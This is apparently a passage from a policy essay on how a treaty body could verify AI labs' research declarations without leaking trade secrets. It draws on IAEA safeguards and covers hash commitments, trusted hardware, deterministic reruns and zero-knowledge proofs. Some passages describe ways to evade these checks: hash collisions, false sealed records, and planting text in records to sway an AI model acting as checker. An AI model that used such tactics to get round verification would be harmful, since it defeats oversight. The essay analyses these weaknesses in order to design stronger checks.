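Managed access would work less well in an AI laboratory. An inspector can often learn what a nuclear workshop is doing without looking closely at its best machine. But to learn whether a training run uses a new optimizer, the inspector has to read the code, which is the secret. The company could show only the few lines that set the size of the run, but then the inspector would learn only about compute.

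Article 15 requires the IAEA to keep a "stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must cover how staff handle confidential information, their conditions of employment and what happens after a breach. The Board reviews it periodically.

Under the UK's *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000*, anyone who unlawfully discloses information about a particular business that they obtained through the protocol can go to prison for up to two years. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information carries the same maximum sentence, while ignoring an official demand for information carries only a fine. A confidentiality agreement with a client does not excuse a refusal to answer.

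The British protection has exceptions, including criminal investigations, import and export controls, emergencies and national security. It also lasts only so long as "the business or activity continues", while Article 15 has no such time limit. If "activity" means a single project, the protection ends when the project does. That would be a serious gap for AI, because competitors could use a list of abandoned ideas to avoid wasting money on the same ones.

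### The leaks so far

The best-known leak of a declaration came from a government, not the IAEA. On 7 May 2009 the US Government Printing Office put a draft of the first American declaration on its website. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains how this happened. The 266-page draft carried an IAEA marking, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", which has no legal force in the United States. A State Department letter called it "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that congressional staff didn't recognise. At the time, American agencies used more than 107 different markings for such documents.

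The draft included the building and vault numbers of a store of highly enriched uranium in Tennessee, with a diagram. A group that campaigns against excessive secrecy found the draft on 1 June and reposted it. The printing office took down its online copy and recovered most of the paper copies, but the auditors could still find the draft online in October.

Opinions differed on whether publishing the draft did any damage. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Senator Christopher Bond, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, who called the draft "a virtual treasure map". Officials told the auditors that its publication didn't appear to have harmed national security, since most of the information was already public, but that collecting the information in one document had made it sensitive. The group that had reposted the draft objected in the Federation of American Scientists'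 *GAO* that the officials' position was inconsistent, because the publication had done no harm.

The officials' reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because they hadn't assessed the effects of the release and relied on having removed anything of direct national security significance beforehand. But they have a point about collecting the information. A complete list of a country's AI research programmes would save a foreign intelligence service a lot of reading, even if every item was already public.

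The IAEA has lost documents too. In May 2025 it told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. They included questions that inspectors planned to ask, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). These were the IAEA's own papers, and neither account mentions other states' declarations. But a determined government got into the files of an organisation with decades of practice at protecting them, and a new AI body would be an even more attractive target. (The IAEA's report about the theft was itself confidential, and Reuters saw it.)

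### An AI idea can fit in a sentence

Some AI methods take almost no work to copy once someone has read about them. In 2022, researchers from the University of Tokyo and Google raised a language model's score on one arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the questions.

Training methods can be nearly as compact. Also in 2022, the AI company DeepMind found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as its earlier model Gopher, but was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla took about the same compute to train and performed clearly better. DeepMind had trained over 400 models to reach this conclusion, but a competitor could apply it without repeating that work.

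Suppose a company in Ruritania had done this study first and had to declare it. Here are three ways to write the entry.

| Entry | What a rival learns | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief:** "Programme to reduce the compute needed for pretraining. 30 staff, 10²⁵ operations this year, Pointsmore data centre." | Almost nothing, since every large developer has such a programme | Compare the compute with the data centre's records |
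| **Medium:** "Study of how to divide a fixed training budget between model size and amount of text. About 400 models." | Which question seems worth asking, but not the answer | Also look for matching papers and job adverts, and for hundreds of runs of varying size in the chip records |
| **Full:** "For a given budget, models should be a quarter of the usual size, with four times the text." | The whole result | Also repeat a few runs to test the claim |

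The medium entry is closest to what the IAEA asks for. The full entry gives a rival all the know-how but adds little for a checker, who needs to know whether the company declared the project, not whether the idea is right. The brief entry protects the know-how, but nearly any discovery about pretraining would fit under it, so a checker could hardly ever show that the company had left something out.

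Even the medium entry would help a rival. If the study took 10²⁴ operations in all, a rival with 1,000 H100 chips could repeat it in about a month. The rival would probably need less time, because the entry would narrow its search.

For AI I would drop the IAEA's request to report how far a project has met its objectives. If the entry changed to "objective met" and the company then tripled the programme's compute, competitors would know the idea worked. The company could instead report that the programme was still running and keep its results in a sealed record. Requiring an update whenever a company's compute passes some multiple of the declared figure has the same drawback, so only the checking body should see the new figure.

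### Sealing the records

A company can seal a record with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, or fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits. Anyone with the file can recompute the fingerprint, and changing one comma in the file changes it completely. There is no known practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint.

Every week, the company would send fingerprints of its research records to the checking body and keep the records themselves. If inspectors later found an unfamiliar optimizer in a large run, they could ask to see the records of the programme it came from and check that they matched the fingerprints.

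A rival could guess a short record, though. If a record only identifies which of 1,000 known methods a team tried, the rival can fingerprint all 1,000 and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each record before fingerprinting it.

It also needs a way to reveal one record without exposing the others. It can combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left, and send only that one. To prove later that a record was among a million, it shows the record, its random number and 20 other fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Those 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes and reveal nothing about the other records.

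This technology is ready to use. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to catch forged website certificates. In 2019 Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed using it for nuclear disarmament. A state would hand over a sealed declaration of its warheads and open it in stages as negotiations progressed.

A fingerprint proves only that a record hasn't changed since a certain date. The company could have fingerprinted a false record and kept the real notes elsewhere. But it would have had to invent the false record before knowing what inspectors would ask, and make it match the chip records.

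Hash functions also become less secure as researchers find ways to attack them. In 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older function. A company could use the same method to prepare a true record and an innocent-looking false one with the same fingerprint, and later reveal whichever suited it. The weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 are a reason to plan for this. A treaty should let the checking body change the function and require companies to fingerprint their old records again.

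### Letting a machine read the secrets

Opening a record still reveals its contents to an inspector. One alternative is for a computer that both sides trust to examine the record and report only the answer.

Nvidia's H100 chips have a sealed mode meant to stop the machine's owner from reading the data inside. The chip also signs a statement about its own state that an outsider can check. A 2024 benchmark found that the mode slowed language models by less than 7% on typical queries. But in October 2025 a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to defeat Nvidia's protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is a problem for a treaty because the party being inspected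 would have that access.

Rerunning a sample of the work at a neutral data centre avoids that problem, but only if the same program gives the same answer each time, and it often doesn't. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a language model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The results depended on how many other requests the chips were handling at once. After engineers rewrote the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. The test took about 1.6 times as long, even after some tuning, which is tolerable for checking a sample.

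Deciding whether a project should have been declared takes judgment, so rerunning a program doesn't settle it. Shumailov and colleagues proposed in January 2025 that two parties who don't trust each other could let an AI model read both sides' secrets in a closed environment and release only an agreed answer. A checking body could ask such a model whether a company's records contained undeclared work on training efficiency, and receive only "yes" or "no".

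I find this the most promising of the hardware ideas, but both governments would have to trust the model, and a company could plant text in its records to influence the model's answers. Each answer also leaks a little information, so the number of questions would need a limit. Experts disagreed about reactor fuel, so a "yes" from the model should lead to a visit rather than an accusation.

### Proving something without showing it

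A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else. A company could in principle use one to prove that a run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, or that its optimizer was on an approved list, without showing the code.

Nuclear physicists have tested a way to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Inspectors shine neutrons through the warhead onto detectors that the host has secretly preloaded with counts, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If a genuine warhead would let 600 neutrons through at some spot, the host preloads 400 there to make 1,000. A fake leaves an uneven pattern. The host can't tailor the preloads to a fake, because the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use with the suspect warhead and which with one they already trust. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed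 the method in 2014, and a team tried it on metal cubes two years later. The method needs a trusted warhead for comparison, and declarable AI research has no such reference object.

It is possible to prove that an AI computation was done correctly, but producing the proof is slow. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved that an image classifier with 10 million parameters had been trained correctly. Each training step, on 16 images, took 15 minutes to prove. A graphics chip does such a step in a small fraction of a second, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Proofs about running a finished model can handle larger models. In 2025 zkPyTorch took about 150 seconds to prove each token from a model with 8 billion parameters, which a single chip can run at more than a hundred tokens a second.

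Proving a whole frontier run is infeasible at these speeds, but inspectors could check a sample. The company would first fingerprint the model's state at every step, so that it couldn't alter the record later. Inspectors would then pick steps at random and demand a proof or a rerun of only those steps. If the company used a forbidden method in 1% of the steps, a sample of 300 would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A new optimizer normally runs at every step, so checking one step would be enough. Sampling only helps once a method has reached a large run that inspectors know about, and it can't reveal a small experiment that nobody fingerprinted.

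### The entry itself is a hint

None of these methods hides a programme's existence, which is sometimes what a rival most wants to know. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time, but did not publish the training method or the model's raw reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly in mathematics and coding.

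OpenAI's announcement was about as detailed as the medium entry in the table. It may not have been decisive, because DeepSeek had published related work on reinforcement learning in February 2024 and might have succeeded without it. But other laboratories learned from the announcement that the approach was worth the money. A declaration would give them that hint earlier, before there was a product to sell.

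The simplest protection is to limit who reads the entries. Under the Additional Protocol, a state's declaration goes to the IAEA and not to other governments, and the state can reject an individual inspector. MIRI's draft agreement is riskier because every party, including rivals of the company under review, would have a representative in the division that reviews research. Permanent staff who don't represent any country would be safer, though the Iranian theft suggests that this wouldn't be enough on its own.

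The long wait before a nuclear declaration arrives also helps protect know-how, because older information is less valuable to competitors. The drawback is that it makes the declaration less useful for early warning. A treaty could give the checking body current entries but give governments only old, combined figures, such as the total compute each country uses for efficiency research.

Spies already know where OpenAI and DeepSeek are, so they would learn little from an entry about either company. A small, unknown team has more to lose, because an entry would reveal both its idea and its address, and it probably can't afford much security. A reporting floor of 10²² operations would exempt most such teams, but then the checking body wouldn't hear about their discoveries.
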